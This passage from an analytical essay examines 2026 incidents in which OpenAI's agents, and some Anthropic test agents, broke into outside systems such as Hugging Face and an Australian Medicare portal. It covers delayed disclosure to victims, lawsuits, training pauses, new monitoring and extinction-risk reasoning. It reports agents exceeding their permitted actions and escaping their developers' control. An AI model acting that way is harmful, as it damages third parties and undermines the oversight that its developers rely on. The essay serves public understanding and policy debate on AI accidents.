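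Australian taxpayers paid for a task force and a review of government systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why those systems had not detected the breach. The government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

As in Lanzhou, the early count was far too low. OpenAI's count rose from four additional services in July to more than 100 organisations by October, although Information Age doesn't say how many of them were harmed. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review past activity.

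### How long victims waited to find out

| Accident | How the people affected found out | Time from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Radiation alarms in Sweden | Two days |
| Lanzhou | Infections at the research institute | About three months |
| 1977 influenza | No government has accepted responsibility | Never |
| Hugging Face | It noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI later found that its agents were responsible | Days for the intrusion, about ten days for its source |
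| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic told them | More than 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI sent an email | 12 weeks |

People who don't know about a breach can't change their passwords or sue. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

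Suppose each breach does $4 million of damage and victims discover one breach in four. A company that pays for every breach victims discover, but doesn't disclose the rest, then expects to pay $1 million per breach. Compulsory reporting would close that gap and help regulators estimate how common these incidents are, which they can't do from the cases companies choose to publish.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. Its email went unread for more than a day and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised, said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, and supported compulsory reporting.

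### Lawsuits over the AI breaches

AI companies have no shared fund like the one for American reactors, so the courts mostly decide who pays for an accident. A California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit in which a public interest law group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The group seeks a court order against future breaches.

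California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. He alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

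According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. For 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than OpenAI spends on its review in half a day. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

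### Whether the pauses protected others or the companies

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its attempts earn. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

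OpenAI paused advanced AI training a second time in September, after another incident with a research model. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research said later that month that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and said in August that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

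In August OpenAI wrote that these pauses had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had raised the share of its computing power used to improve alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend, to a "low double-digit percentage". Gan's race model assumes that labs spend 5% on safety.

But a company that cared only about itself would also have had good reasons to pause. Its agents had broken into its own systems, and it faced lawsuits and possible new regulation. Fortune points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its handling of the breach was likely to affect the price. OpenAI's own explanation is also consistent with either motive. The company says the measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach, according to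 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Telling victims about a breach they hadn't noticed is better evidence of concern for others, because the company might have been better off staying silent. Anthropic told such victims within days of finding the breaches. OpenAI took about a month in the Medicare case, which suggests that it gave some weight to the interests of the people affected but didn't put them first. Even so, a company may disclose a breach because it expects the news to leak.

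Anthropic's disclosure also shows one company's accident making another more careful, as happened among nuclear operators. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other labs to review their own tests, then listed several ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. Both responses make sense for a company that shares a reputation with its rivals but also competes with them.

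On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Neither company promised to slow down alone, which is what the race models would predict. The White House Accord later that month didn't limit how fast they could develop AI either.

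The pauses therefore show that AI companies will give up weeks of training when a danger has become visible and embarrassing, but not whether a company would do the same if it alone knew of the danger and only outsiders would be harmed.

### From limited accidents to extinction

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The attack is strong evidence that agents can harm outsiders whom nobody meant to involve, but much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Killing everyone would require agents to do things that these agents did not, such as holding out against a worldwide effort to stop them.

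The other accidents have the same limitation. A reactor contains a fixed amount of fuel, and the bacteria in Lanzhou didn't spread from person to person. Counting more accidents of these types would help us predict the next one, but extinction would probably need a different cause, such as a virus that is both very contagious and very deadly.

Even if large disasters were only bigger versions of small ones, the estimate would depend heavily on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. If accidents harming ten times as many people are a tenth as common, an accident that harmed 10 billion people, slightly more than are alive today, would be a million times rarer than one that harmed 10,000, as in Lanzhou. If they are a fifth as common, it would be only about 16,000 times rarer, making it 64 times as likely as under the first assumption. A short list of small accidents isn't enough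 to determine which assumption is right.

The absence of extinctions from the record isn't reassuring either. Only a civilization that has survived so far can look at its record, so the record would contain no extinctions even if the risk had been high.

People also change what they do after an accident. Governments negotiated a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach of Hugging Face. Estimates of future risk based on past accidents are therefore too high if these changes work, but too low if they fix only the last failure while the technology becomes more powerful.
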